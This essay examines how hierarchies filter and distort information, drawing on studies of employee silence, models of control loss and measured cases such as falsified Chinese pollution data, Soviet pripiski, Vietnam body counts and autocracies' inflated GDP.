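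A diary study partly answers this worry. Yu, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Hushed silence or a null voice?*, collected 950 daily entries over three weeks from 109 employees who worked under 13 mid-level officers, or almost nine entries per person. Researchers can therefore compare days when an employee saw a colleague abused with days when the same employee did not, so a permanently anxious temperament is less likely to explain the result. A bad day at work could still produce abuse, fear and silence together.

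These employees were bystanders to the abuse, and seeing it made them more afraid. Fear was associated with silence among less proactive people, while more proactive people tended to speak up to protect themselves. Statistically, fear accounted for the whole connection between seeing abuse and these behaviors. Fear may be harder to notice in the employees who speak up. A boss who berates one person in front of others may still hear a good deal from them and conclude that they are not afraid of him.

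### Why people keep quiet and why they speak up

Two large reviews suggest that what makes people less silent does not necessarily make them speak up more. One of them, *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees to find which factors best predict silence and which best predict "voice", the researchers' word for speaking up with ideas or concerns. Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it, accounted for a large part of the explained variation in silence. Factors such as autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, accounted for a large part of the explained variation in voice.

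Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) reached a similar result in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. Silence depended more on psychological safety, and voice more on whether employees thought they could have an impact. Their meta-analysis covered 162 papers, according to a summary by Psych Safety. Sherf and colleagues then replicated the findings by following employees for six months.

If the railway ministry stops punishing depot managers for bad news, they have one less reason to hide dead engines. But a manager who thinks the ministry will do nothing about the engines still has little reason to report them. The healthcare employee whose letters went unanswered may have stopped writing for the same reason, rather than out of fear. The people at the top couldn't tell from the silence whether their staff were afraid or thought reporting was useless.

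These relationships are usually moderate. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 people, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a pattern of more silence and less voice. This means that one accounts for about 13 per cent of the variance in the other. The correlation does not show whether keeping quiet wears people out or worn-out people stop bothering to speak.

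The pooled studies of silence have the same limitation. A meta-analysis of 63,000 people estimates a correlation very precisely, but it can't show what causes it. This research mostly shows that employees who feel unsafe say they hold things back. The threat account predicts this, but few of the studies made people feel less safe and then measured how their reports changed.

### When a stronger boss hears more

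Some evidence, however, suggests that a manager's willingness to listen does little to bring him bad news. In 2009 Kato and colleagues surveyed 137 business units in 21 Japanese firms and received 874 responses. They asked middle managers how much of the bad news from the operational level that the head of the unit ought to know reached him. The head's willingness to listen had a correlation of only 0.18 with how much he knew, and it made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. The correlations were higher for his influence with top management and people outside the unit (0.37) and for how closely managers followed the unit's formal plan (0.38). Willingness to listen did help with strategic ideas, which middle managers were apparently happier to volunteer.

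Kato and colleagues suggest that a "soft" approach may not get people to report operational problems, and that discipline and a powerful boss may be necessary. Their results are correlations too, and the seven factors they tested together explained only about a quarter of the differences between units. The question concerned what the head knew, not who told him, so an influential head might have had better sources elsewhere.

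The result for formal plans fits the threat account more easily. A plan states what should have happened by a given date, so a missed target is hard to conceal for long. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that subordinates will usually report what the superior is going to learn anyway, because they prefer to tell him first. A manager working to a plan expects a higher chance of discovery, so honesty may be the better choice even under a severe boss.

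Amore, Garofalo and Guerra (2022), in *How Leaders Influence (un)Ethical Behaviors Within Organizations*, tested the effect of a boss's power in an experiment with 240 students in Valencia, divided into groups of one leader and three workers. In each of ten rounds, everyone reported a die roll, and higher reports earned the group more money. Each worker could let a computer roll and report the number, which ruled out cheating, or roll a real die in private and type in any number. Before choosing, the workers saw which method their leader was using. In half the groups, the leader could also punish workers by deciding how to divide the workers' share of the money.

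Workers chose the tamper-proof method more often when their leader had freely chosen it and could punish them. Their odds of choosing it were roughly 2.6 to 3.7 times as high as under a leader who had chosen to self-report, depending on the statistical model. When leaders could not punish, the odds were about 1.6 to 1.7 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. When the experimenters assigned the leader's method, workers did not follow it to any significant extent. Workers never learned during the game how the leader had divided the money, so the possibility of punishment was enough to influence them.

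Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Leaders who were free to choose picked the tamper-proof method in only 27 of 200 decisions, so the encouraging result is based on few cases. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that threat can make reports more honest if subordinates think the boss wants honesty.

Most of these leaders did not seem to want it. Inflated rolls raised everyone's pay, including the leader's, and about half of all the rolls reported in the groups were sixes, when chance would produce one in six. Amore and colleagues also found that leaders who self-reported were more likely to cut the pay of workers who had let the computer report for them, and so had given up the chance to lie. Leaders who used the tamper-proof method did not single out workers who reported their own rolls.

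## How distortion accumulates from one level to the next

The volunteers in the role-playing experiments reported to a single superior, who heard about three-quarters of what mattered. In a ministry, that superior would report to her own superior and leave out something more. If every level passes on a share *r* of what matters, *n* levels pass on *r*ⁿ. Even if each official passes on 90 per cent, five in a row let through only 59 per cent, and seven let through less than half. If each passed on three-quarters, as the volunteers did, five would let through 24 per cent.

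Exaggeration compounds as a figure passes up a hierarchy. If each of five levels raises the figure by 10 per cent, the final one is 61 per cent too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A district that has 1,000 tonnes of coal then appears in the ministry's books with about 1,610 tonnes.

Omission and exaggeration lead to different mistakes. A ministry that hears of only 59 faults out of 100 can repair those but will leave the rest alone. If it believes in 610 tonnes of coal that don't exist, it may try to use them. Requisitioning a quarter of every district's reported stock, for example, would take 403 tonnes from this one, or 40 per cent of its actual coal. Officials who inflated harvest figures during China's Great Leap famine of 1958 to 1961 exposed villages to excessive grain requisitions in the same way.

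Exaggeration is easier to correct than omission, at least in principle. A minister who knows that each of five levels adds 10 per cent can divide the reported figure by 1.61 to recover the true one, but he can't use arithmetic to recover a fault that nobody mentioned. Even correcting exaggeration requires knowing the rate. If he knows only that each level adds between 5 and 15 per cent, the true figure behind a reported 1,000 tonnes could be anywhere from about 500 to about 780.

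Errors compound this badly only when every level errs in the same direction. If each level is equally likely to raise a figure by 10 per cent or cut it by 10 per cent, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error after five levels is about 23 per cent. Fear and flattery do more damage than carelessness because they bias every level the same way.

### Tullock, Downs and Williamson

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the American foreign service, compared a bureaucracy to the children's game of "whispering down the lane". In a passage that Econlib quotes, he wrote that the amount of error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Strictly, it is accuracy that falls exponentially. If each person garbles a tenth of what is still correct, the share of error goes from 10 per cent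 to 19, 27, 34 and 41, rising by less each time because less remains to garble. Tullock concluded that some tasks need more coordination than any hierarchy large enough to perform them can achieve.

Tullock also thought that officials had a motive to distort: an official's career depends on pleasing his superiors, so he may have no incentive to pass on the truth. A column on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, describes the comforting view he rejected, in which each rank of an intelligence service passes up the best of what it receives until the president reads a two-page memo and knows more than anyone else.

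In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a short outline of the theory in his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs wrote that distortions often "become cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises. Those at the top may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions. Downs argued that orders are distorted too, because each official interprets them to his own benefit on the way down, so people at the bottom may do things unrelated to what the top intended. If five levels each lose a tenth of the meaning in both directions, only 35 per cent survives the round trip.

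Oliver Williamson turned the idea into a theory of how large a firm can grow in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), starting from Boulding's remark about decision-makers in imaginary worlds. His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints the passage. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and after eighteen people had copied one another's drawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Williamson's "control loss" can therefore occur without dishonesty, though he expected it to be worse where subordinates had their own aims.

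In his model, a subordinate carries out a fraction *α* of what his superior intends. Each manager oversees *s* people, so a firm with *n* levels has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ workers at the bottom, and each produces only *α*ⁿ⁻¹ of what he would under perfect direction. Workers earn *w*, pay rises by a factor *β* with each rank, and a perfectly directed worker's output is worth *P* after the cost of materials. The most profitable number of levels, as Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives it, is

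*n* = 1 + [ln(*w*/*P*) + ln(*s*/(*s* − *β*)) + ln(ln *s* / ln(*αs*))] / ln *α*.

An invented example shows how the output lost at each level limits a firm's growth. Suppose that each manager oversees ten people, pay rises by half with each rank, and a perfectly directed worker would produce output worth twice his wage. Once a firm has a few levels, total pay, including the managers', is about 59 per cent of what perfectly directed workers would produce, and adding more levels hardly changes this. But each added level reduces the share of that ideal output that workers produce. If *α* is 0.9, they produce 66 per cent of it in a firm with five levels, which leaves a profit. With six levels they produce 59 per cent, which barely covers total pay, and with seven they produce 53 per cent and the firm loses money.

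| Share of intentions carried out at each level (*α*) | Most profitable number of levels | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.92 | 7 | 1 million |
| 0.95 | 11 | 10 billion |

If *α* were 0.95, the optimal firm would employ more people than there are on earth, so something other than control loss, such as a shortage of customers, would have to limit its size. Nobody knows a real firm's *α* to within two percentage points. Williamson shows why firm size could have a limit, but his formula is a poor way to estimate it.

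Mookherjee notes that Williamson assumes the loss at each level without explaining it, and that economists have found the idea hard to derive from people's incentives. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tried to do so in 1978, using a model in which managers exist to catch people shirking. They concluded that if employees can't tell when someone is watching them, adding levels need not limit the size of a firm. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, citing a 1981 mathematical refutation.

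### When one level's filtering depends on another's

The formula *r*ⁿ assumes that the fifth official is as likely to drop a report as the first was. In practice, news that embarrasses one official often embarrasses the next. Suppose that half of all reports are harmless and every level passes them all on, while the other half contain bad news and each level passes on 80 per cent of those it receives. The first level still passes on 90 per cent of the total. After five levels 66 per cent remains, more than the 59 per cent the formula gives. But only a third of the bad news has survived, and it now makes up a quarter of what the governor reads instead of half. A governor who judged his hierarchy by the volume of reports reaching him would miss this loss.

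Officials also anticipate what others in the chain will conceal. Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, models a chain in which only the person at the bottom sees the facts, and everyone above can pass on all or part of what they receive but cannot add to it. Each person announces in advance a rule for what to reveal, knowing the rules of those below and the preferences of those above. Mahzoon proves that any outcome of this game can also arise when the first person does all the concealing and everyone else passes on everything. The first person works out what those above would hide and sends only a report they will pass on unchanged.

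When the governor has just two options, such as paying for new engines or refusing, a few pivotal people determine how much he learns, however long the chain is. In the simplest version, only one person is pivotal. Two people with sharply opposed interests can block all information, as can one person who would reveal nothing if she reported alone. As a simplified example, suppose five officials conceal any failure involving fewer than 10, 20, 50, 20 and 10 engines respectively. The governor hears only of failures involving 50 or more, and adding ten officials with thresholds of 50 or lower would make no difference.

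Mahzoon also finds that the governor can learn more by adding a well-chosen deputy at the top of the chain. The deputy can only withhold information, but if the depots know she won't pass on a request for engines without good evidence, they have to provide it. This works only if everyone knows the rules and sticks to them after seeing the news, which a frightened manager can't be relied on to do. In a cheap-talk version of the chain, which Mahzoon attributes to Ambrus and colleagues, intermediaries generally cannot improve the information, and their order doesn't matter.

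Superiors may also correct what they receive. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could offset errors so well that organisations might grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this impossible, because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true when a report omits a fault, but a superior who knows that a depot adds 10 per cent to its figures can remove the excess and pass on a more accurate figure than she received. Her own superior, however, may then make the same correction again. If the true figure is 1,000 and the depot reports 1,100, correcting it twice reduces it to 909.

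Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that distortion also accumulates over time. They simulated an honest superior and an honest subordinate who occasionally misunderstand each other. A misinformed superior asks for the wrong information, and the answers misinform her further, so her next questions are worse. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision rounds each, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. They conjecture that every organisation must end this way, though they acknowledge that the model proves nothing. Control did not collapse in an earlier version, where poor questions produced proportionately poor answers. It collapsed only after they assumed that answers deteriorate faster than questions, which they defend with experiments on memory.

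### Do managers in taller hierarchies pass on less?

So far we have assumed that *r* stays the same however long the chain is. Economists and psychologists have predicted that it changes with the chain's length, but in opposite directions. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that a middle manager with more superiors should pass on more proposals, because they will catch the bad ones she passes on but never see the good ones she rejects. Organisational psychologists expected her to pass on fewer, because she might fear criticism for endorsing a bad idea or lose interest when people far above her make the decision.

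Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested these predictions at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited them all to submit ideas online. A middle manager read each idea and either dealt with it alongside her colleagues, if she judged that it mattered locally, or passed it to her superiors, if she judged that it mattered to the whole business unit. Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 of these assessments by 110 managers, allowing for the length and subject of the proposal and for similarities between the manager and the employee.

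Managers in units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up. Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimate that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number passed up by about 10 per cent. Steepness made no difference to how many ideas managers kept for local use, so these managers were not simply harder to please. However, Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy by business unit, and the company had only three main units. They allowed for differences in size, but almost any other difference between the units could have produced the result.

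They then ran an experiment with 60 students, each playing a middle manager with one or two simulated superiors. In each round, students saw rough estimates of the quality of ten ideas, five of them good, and could pay to learn the exact quality of up to six. They then chose which ideas to pass on, and earned more when the organisation accepted good ideas and rejected bad ones. Some students also paid a fine for each bad idea they passed on, to represent fear of criticism. Others paid a fee for every idea they passed on, to represent the trouble of dealing with a remote decision-maker.

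Adding a second superior reduced the number of ideas students passed on by about two per round with the fee, but by only about a tenth of an idea with the fine. Students who paid neither passed on slightly more when they had two superiors, as Sah and Stiglitz would predict, but that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier pilot, science and engineering students from a highly selective college clearly passed on more with two superiors.

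Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters much more than fear, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Students could avoid most fines by checking ideas before passing them on, but they could not avoid the fee. They were also forwarding suggestions, so we can infer little from the result about how an official handles news that could get him fired.

If the effect is real, the simple formula underestimates how much information a long chain loses. If lengthening a hierarchy to five levels also lowers the share each level passes on from 90 to 80 per cent, 33 per cent gets through instead of 59. If Sah and Stiglitz are right about some organisations, adding levels there raises the share each level passes on, which offsets part of the loss.

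### Why organisations keep the chain of command

The simplest reason distortion accumulates is that nobody at the top has time to listen to everyone. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites a rule from Downs's 1967 book that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. Removing levels gives each manager more subordinates and less time for each. If 100 workers report to managers who oversee ten people each, a message takes two steps to reach the top. If managers oversee five, it takes three. If managers with five subordinates preserve 95 per cent of the meaning at each step, 86 per cent reaches the top. Managers with ten would have to preserve about 93 per cent at each step to match that. Whether removing levels gives those at the top a more accurate picture depends on how much accuracy managers lose by having more subordinates.

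Repeated filtering also keeps out bad proposals. Suppose each of two managers approves 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones. If an idea needs both approvals, 64 per cent of the good ideas and 4 per cent of the bad ones pass. If either manager can approve it alone, 96 per cent of the good ideas pass, but so do 36 per cent of the bad ones. An organisation that could be ruined by one bad project may sensibly prefer to require both approvals. This defence does not extend to warnings, because a superior who wrongly rejects a warning leaves the danger in place.

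Many organisations discourage employees from going over their boss's head. Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, offer an explanation based on hiring rather than saving time. A manager who hires someone abler than himself risks losing his job to her, so he may deliberately hire someone weak. If subordinates can't easily reach top management, an able one is less of a threat, and the manager has less reason to avoid hiring her.

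Their model has an owner, a manager and a worker, whom the manager hires. The owner keeps the manager if results are good, unless she learns that the worker is better than he is, in which case she promotes the worker. Suppose an incompetent manager gets good results 60 per cent of the time with an able worker and 40 per cent with a poor one. If the worker can't reach the owner, the manager is more likely to keep his job if he hires the able one. If an able worker reaches the owner half the time, the manager's chance of keeping his job with that worker falls to 30 per cent, so he prefers the poor one. With these numbers, the able worker is the safer choice only if that worker's chance of reaching the owner is below one in three.

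In Friebel and Raith's model, closing the channel also makes it harder to discover an incompetent manager, so the owner may do best with a closed, partly open or fully open one, depending on the numbers. They expect firms to restrict communication more when it is difficult to check whom managers hire, when good recruits are costly to find, and when employees receive much of their reward late in their careers. A firm could instead promote by seniority, guarantee managers their jobs, let a central department do the hiring, or promote able subordinates into other units.

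Their evidence is mostly indirect. They quote management writers who warn that managers resent subordinates who bypass them, and they cite a 1997 survey in which only 9 per cent of 305 firms had employees appraise their superiors. Firms might avoid such appraisals simply because managers retaliate against the employees who write them, and neither source shows that managers hire weaker people when subordinates can go over their heads. The model also lets the worker report only that she is better than her boss. In a real depot she might also know that 100 engines are dead, and if the ministry protects its hiring by stopping her from going over his head, it may not hear about them.

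## How far reports depart from reality where both can be measured

Researchers can measure filtering when they have two figures for the same thing, one reported by a subordinate and one produced independently. The independent figure might come from a satellite, an automatic instrument or an archive that opened decades later. The two can differ even if nobody lied, because the independent figure may be wrong or may measure something slightly different. Much of the work in these studies is therefore ruling out innocent explanations.

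### Air pollution in Chinese cities

For years, the officials responsible for air quality in Chinese cities also measured it. Local environmental bureaus sent their readings to the central government, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report lower numbers than it had measured. It had a reason to do so once the central government made cleaner air one of the targets that affected local officials' promotion.

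Public doubts about official air-pollution readings grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher. The government later ordered cities to connect their monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. Some cities had to finish by 1 January 2013 and others by 1 January 2014.

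Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used these dates to measure how far the old reports had been from the truth. They studied PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations in 123 cities. The air should not suddenly become dirtier on the day a city changes how it reports, so they used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one trend to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, and measuring the gap between the two on that day. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed up.

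In the 2020 working-paper version, the jump is 35 micrograms per cubic metre and the average reading after the switch is 99.5, so the 35 per cent is a share of the higher, post-switch average. Greenstone and colleagues also trained a neural network, a program that learns statistical patterns from examples, to predict PM10 from satellite images and weather. For the period before the switch, its estimates averaged 29 per cent more than the cities had reported.

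The cities kept the equipment and method they already used for PM10, which suggests that new instruments did not cause the jump. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, and neither did readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities, which suggests that the air had not suddenly become worse. The new system required 20 hours of data for each daily average instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this change could not explain the result. Some cities switched before their deadline, and a city with something to hide might have picked a season when the air was improving, which would have made the jump look smaller. Among the 84 cities that switched exactly on the deadline, the jump was 57 micrograms.

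Readings for other pollutants are the best evidence that officials altered the PM10 figures deliberately. The central government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials gained little by understating anything else. After the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. Careless record-keeping would probably have affected all three pollutants.

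Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was clearly above zero in only 33 of them, and it exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, so the centre's picture was least accurate for the cities where it most needed to act. A city that reported 75 when its true level was 150 looked the same as one that accurately reported 75. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did not clearly predict underreporting, which suggests that the target led officials to underreport even if they were not especially corrupt in other ways. The results do not show whether these officials feared blame or hoped for promotion.

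### Which complaints went up

The Chinese monitors provide a true figure to compare with a false one. But an official can also mislead his superiors by choosing which facts to report, and researchers can detect this only if they can see what he knew and left out.

In December 2014, somebody leaked the emails of a prefecture's Communist Party propaganda department in south central China. A prefecture is the level of government between a county and a province. Part of the department's job was to watch for online complaints that were making the public angry and report them to the province. It also wrote reports that stayed inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, could compare all the complaints the department recorded with those it passed on. They found 1,412 complaints from January to November 2014, of which the department reported 590 to the province.

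| Subject of the complaint | Recorded | Passed up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county counted as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's top leaders had been born or had worked there. The department told the province about online complaints that a police chief in one county had tortured suspects into confessing. It did not pass on similar complaints from another county that around ten city-management officers had severely beaten citizens outside a building where officials were holding a conference on social stability.

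Complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing were still much less likely to be passed up when Pan and Chen allowed for how many people each complaint affected, how angry it was, whether the writer had experienced the problem personally and whether solving it would need the province. They included these factors because the department might have been withholding complaints that were trivial or that the prefecture could settle itself. Complaints that affected a group were also less likely to be passed up than those that affected one person or household, and angry ones less likely than mild ones. One would expect the opposite if the department were selecting the complaints that mattered. The evidence that it protected favoured counties is weaker, because that difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level once Pan and Chen took other factors into account.

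The head of the propaganda department had reason to be loyal to the prefecture, because its leaders, not the province's propaganda officials, decided his promotion. Leaving things out was also fairly safe, because he still sent regular reports and every complaint in them was real. As a result, accusations against the prefecture made up about one in 18 of the complaints he recorded but only one in 35 of those the province read.

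Anyone in the province could have found many of the missing complaints with a search engine. About 84 per cent of all complaints were on websites the prefecture had no power to censor. Pan and Chen infer that provincial officials were not looking very hard, since otherwise the omissions would have been risky.

The emails come from a single prefecture, and Pan and Chen cannot be certain the emails are genuine, though the archive is so large and messy that forgery seems unlikely. The department's officials may also have passed information to the province by telephone or in person. The complaints are accusations that the department had no duty to investigate, so the comparison shows which accusations the province missed but cannot show how much corruption it missed.

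### Soviet factories and farms

Soviet managers called goods that existed only in their reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The state judged a factory by whether it fulfilled its plan, and missing a month's target by one percentage point could cost the director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary.

The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed people who had left the Soviet Union about how managers there coped, and published the results in 1957. His interviewees said that inventing a figure outright was "a great crime and was rarely risked", but that managers often "prolonged the day" by counting some of next month's output in this month's report. Later interviewers also heard that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones were rare.

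The frauds appear larger in the archives than in the emigrants' accounts. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, used summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and the records of 88 investigations between 1943 and 1962 in which the party's control commission found the complaint justified. Where the records give the size of the false claim, it averaged about a quarter of the plan. But these are cases that somebody caught and thought worth writing up, so they probably include too many large frauds, and the emigrants may have been right about what was typical.

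One investigation dealt with a tank factory in the Urals. On 31 August 1943 the factory reported to Moscow that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not complete the plan until 15 September. That left too little time for September's plan, 44 per cent of which was still unfinished on 30 September. The regional party secretary found out and, instead of exposing the director, told him to catch up quietly by 5 October. The factory reported success on 2 October and won third prize in a national competition four days later. The control commissioner wrote that the workers had started grumbling because they knew they had not earned the prize.

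Farms had a harder problem because they had to account for goods that would never exist. In November 1960 officials in one Ukrainian district gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, which the farms promised to deliver in spring. The state paid 340 roubles a tonne. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they made a fictitious purchase of the same potatoes from the state at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. On paper the farms had met their plan and the state had bought and sold 2,000 tonnes. The farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and people in the industrial east, where the potatoes should have gone, went without. In another district, farm managers sent agents to buy dairy products from city shops to sell to the state a second time.

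Schemes like these needed accomplices. A customer would notice if his potatoes never arrived, so the seller had to include him in the scheme, and the local party often helped because its own reputation depended on the same plan. The party investigations found an average of five people involved, and one found 76. Checking one official's report against another's might have caught a manager acting alone, but it was much less useful against a group.

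The authorities rarely found these frauds, or at least rarely pursued them. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered prosecutors to stop being lenient. The courts then held about 160 trials in a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories, and within a year new cases had almost stopped. Harrison thinks undetected small frauds outnumbered the recorded ones by a hundred to one or more. He bases this partly on an analogy with surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admit to fabricating data and 34 per cent to less serious questionable practices, so the figure is very rough.

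Punishment depended mainly on timing. During the campaign the courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people they tried, sent most of them to prison and sentenced four to death. In ordinary years, when the party dealt with the cases itself, four out of five ended with a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Harrison found no relation between these penalties and the size of the fraud. By the depot manager's calculation, most Soviet managers had good reason to lie. They would certainly lose the bonus if they reported a shortfall, whereas they were unlikely to be caught lying and the punishment was usually mild.

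The regime, though harsh, put up with false reports partly because experienced managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned from the purges of the 1930s how much harm came from destroying them. Superiors also found it hard to tell a manager who cheated for himself from one who broke the rules to keep production going. In either case, knowing about an old offence gave them a hold over him. Harrison adds that the plan itself could be wrong. Correcting it would have meant admitting a mistake at the top, which a false report let everybody avoid.

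The scandal in Riazan province illustrates this last point. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to match American meat consumption within a few years, and Riazan's party chief, Aleksei Larionov, promised enormous increases. His officials slaughtered breeding stock, counted the same meat more than once and included deliveries that had not happened yet. Riazan could not keep these promises. Larionov shot himself, and in January 1961 the affair became a public scandal. Harrison argues that the lies did less damage than honesty would have, because meeting the target honestly would have required slaughtering even more animals. That is true if the target is treated as fixed. An accurate early report might have persuaded Khrushchev to lower it, though he had publicly endorsed Larionov's promises and would not have welcomed the news.

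Economists outside the Soviet Union hoped that padding would not distort the growth rate. Alec Nove argued in 1956 that managers had no reason to cheat more in one year than in another. If every year's reported output is 10 per cent too high, growth of 5 per cent still appears as 5 per cent. Harrison's records don't fit this argument well, because the investigated cases cluster around the war, Stalin's last full year and 1960, and the frauds were larger when they were more common. He thinks managers copied one another, and cheating spread until there was too much of it to hide.

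### American counts in Vietnam

The American army in Vietnam worked for an elected government in a country with a free press, and its officers risked a poor appraisal, not prison. They still had strong reasons to inflate their numbers. The strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so commanders judged units largely by how many bodies they reported. Hardly anyone could check these reports, because going back to count the dead after a battle was dangerous and a dead villager looked much like a dead guerrilla.

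For his book *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had held command in Vietnam. About three in five said that officers often inflated the body counts, and only 2 per cent thought the counts were a valid measure of progress. The generals had less to fear by then, though some may also have welcomed the chance to blame the lost war on the statistics.

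The size of the exaggeration is harder to establish. The official American total for 1965 to 1974 was about 950,000 enemy dead. In *America in Vietnam* (1978), the historian Guenter Lewy cut this by 30 per cent, following the opinion of Defense Department officials, and assumed that a third of the remainder were civilians, which left about 444,000. In 1995 the Vietnamese government announced that 1.1 million communist fighters had died in the war. Its figure covers a longer period and presumably includes many people who died of disease or in bombing where no American could count them. The American total may therefore have been more accurate than the individual reports behind it, because invented deaths partly offset uncounted ones. But errors that cancel out over a decade would not help a general judge whether last week's operation had worked.

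The army also tried to measure its control of the countryside. From 1967, American advisers graded each hamlet every month from A (most secure) to E, with V for hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas. Each adviser was partly grading his own work. At the end of that year, the ratings placed about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, the communists launched the Tet offensive across the country. The attackers mainly struck towns and cities, and a village could be quiet because the guerrillas were preparing to fight somewhere else, so the offensive doesn't quite prove that the grades were worthless, though people often cite it as proof.

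The army later changed the method. Advisers answered a long list of more factual questions, and a computer combined the answers using a formula they did not know, which made it hard for them to aim for a particular grade. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin relied on this in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), where they compared similar hamlets whose scores the computer had rounded up or down. But an adviser could still give rosier answers to every question.

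### Economic growth and night-time lights

Each of these cases covers one country. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared governments across the world using satellite records of light at night. As an economy grows, people generally light more streets, shops and houses, and a statistics office can't easily fake that light. Martinez measured how much reported GDP, the value of everything a country produces, grew for a given growth in light, and checked whether this differed between democracies and autocracies.

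The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies, and he estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, he used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7. Nove's argument does not apply here, because the growth rate itself is too high and the errors accumulate. If a country began with accurate figures and then reported 2 per cent growth as 2.7 per cent for 21 years, its reported GDP would end about 15 per cent above the true one.

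Martinez has to assume that light would follow growth in the same way in autocracies and democracies if everyone reported honestly. *Lost in Translation?*, a review of economists' work with satellite images, warns that the older images are too coarse for small areas, though this matters less for whole countries. A more serious worry is that autocracies may grow in ways that produce less light. The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development.

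He also found that the gap was wider when governments had more to gain from exaggeration. A 2018 draft lists years of low growth, the months before elections and the years after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, he said the excess lies in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check, and not in foreign trade, where the trading partner also keeps records. This alone doesn't prove exaggeration, since an autocracy might really spend more on things that emit little light, such as soldiers' pay. But such spending doesn't as easily explain why the gap also widens before elections and after the loss of aid.

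None of this shows who is deceiving whom. A ruler may know the true growth rate and publish a better one to impress voters, investors or other governments. Or provincial officials may inflate their figures out of fear or ambition, so that the ruler believes the inflated total. Only the second case involves filtering, but the published number could be the same in both, and some countries probably have both problems.

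Local exaggeration is easier to see in China, where until 2020 cities calculated their own GDP separately from the national figure, and their leaders' careers depended partly on the result. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, compared the reports of 292 cities with night-time lights from 2011 to 2019 and found that cities overstated growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points. They got the same average when they used the central government's national figure as the benchmark. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had falsified their fiscal data for years. The central government did not have to believe local figures because it had its own, but Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP estimates were unreliable.

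The timing Martinez found suggests that some of the exaggeration elsewhere comes from the top. Poor countries have a reason not to look too prosperous while they still qualify for aid. A finance minister would know this, but the end of aid gives a district official who is afraid of his governor no more reason to exaggerate.

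## China's Great Leap famine, 1958 to 1961

In 1958 China's central government had almost nothing to check its provinces' harvest reports against. The national statistics bureau had no local offices, the state had closed the private grain markets where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and the newspapers were full of reports of miraculous harvests. In the 2010s, by contrast, the government could compare cities' growth figures with its own national estimate.

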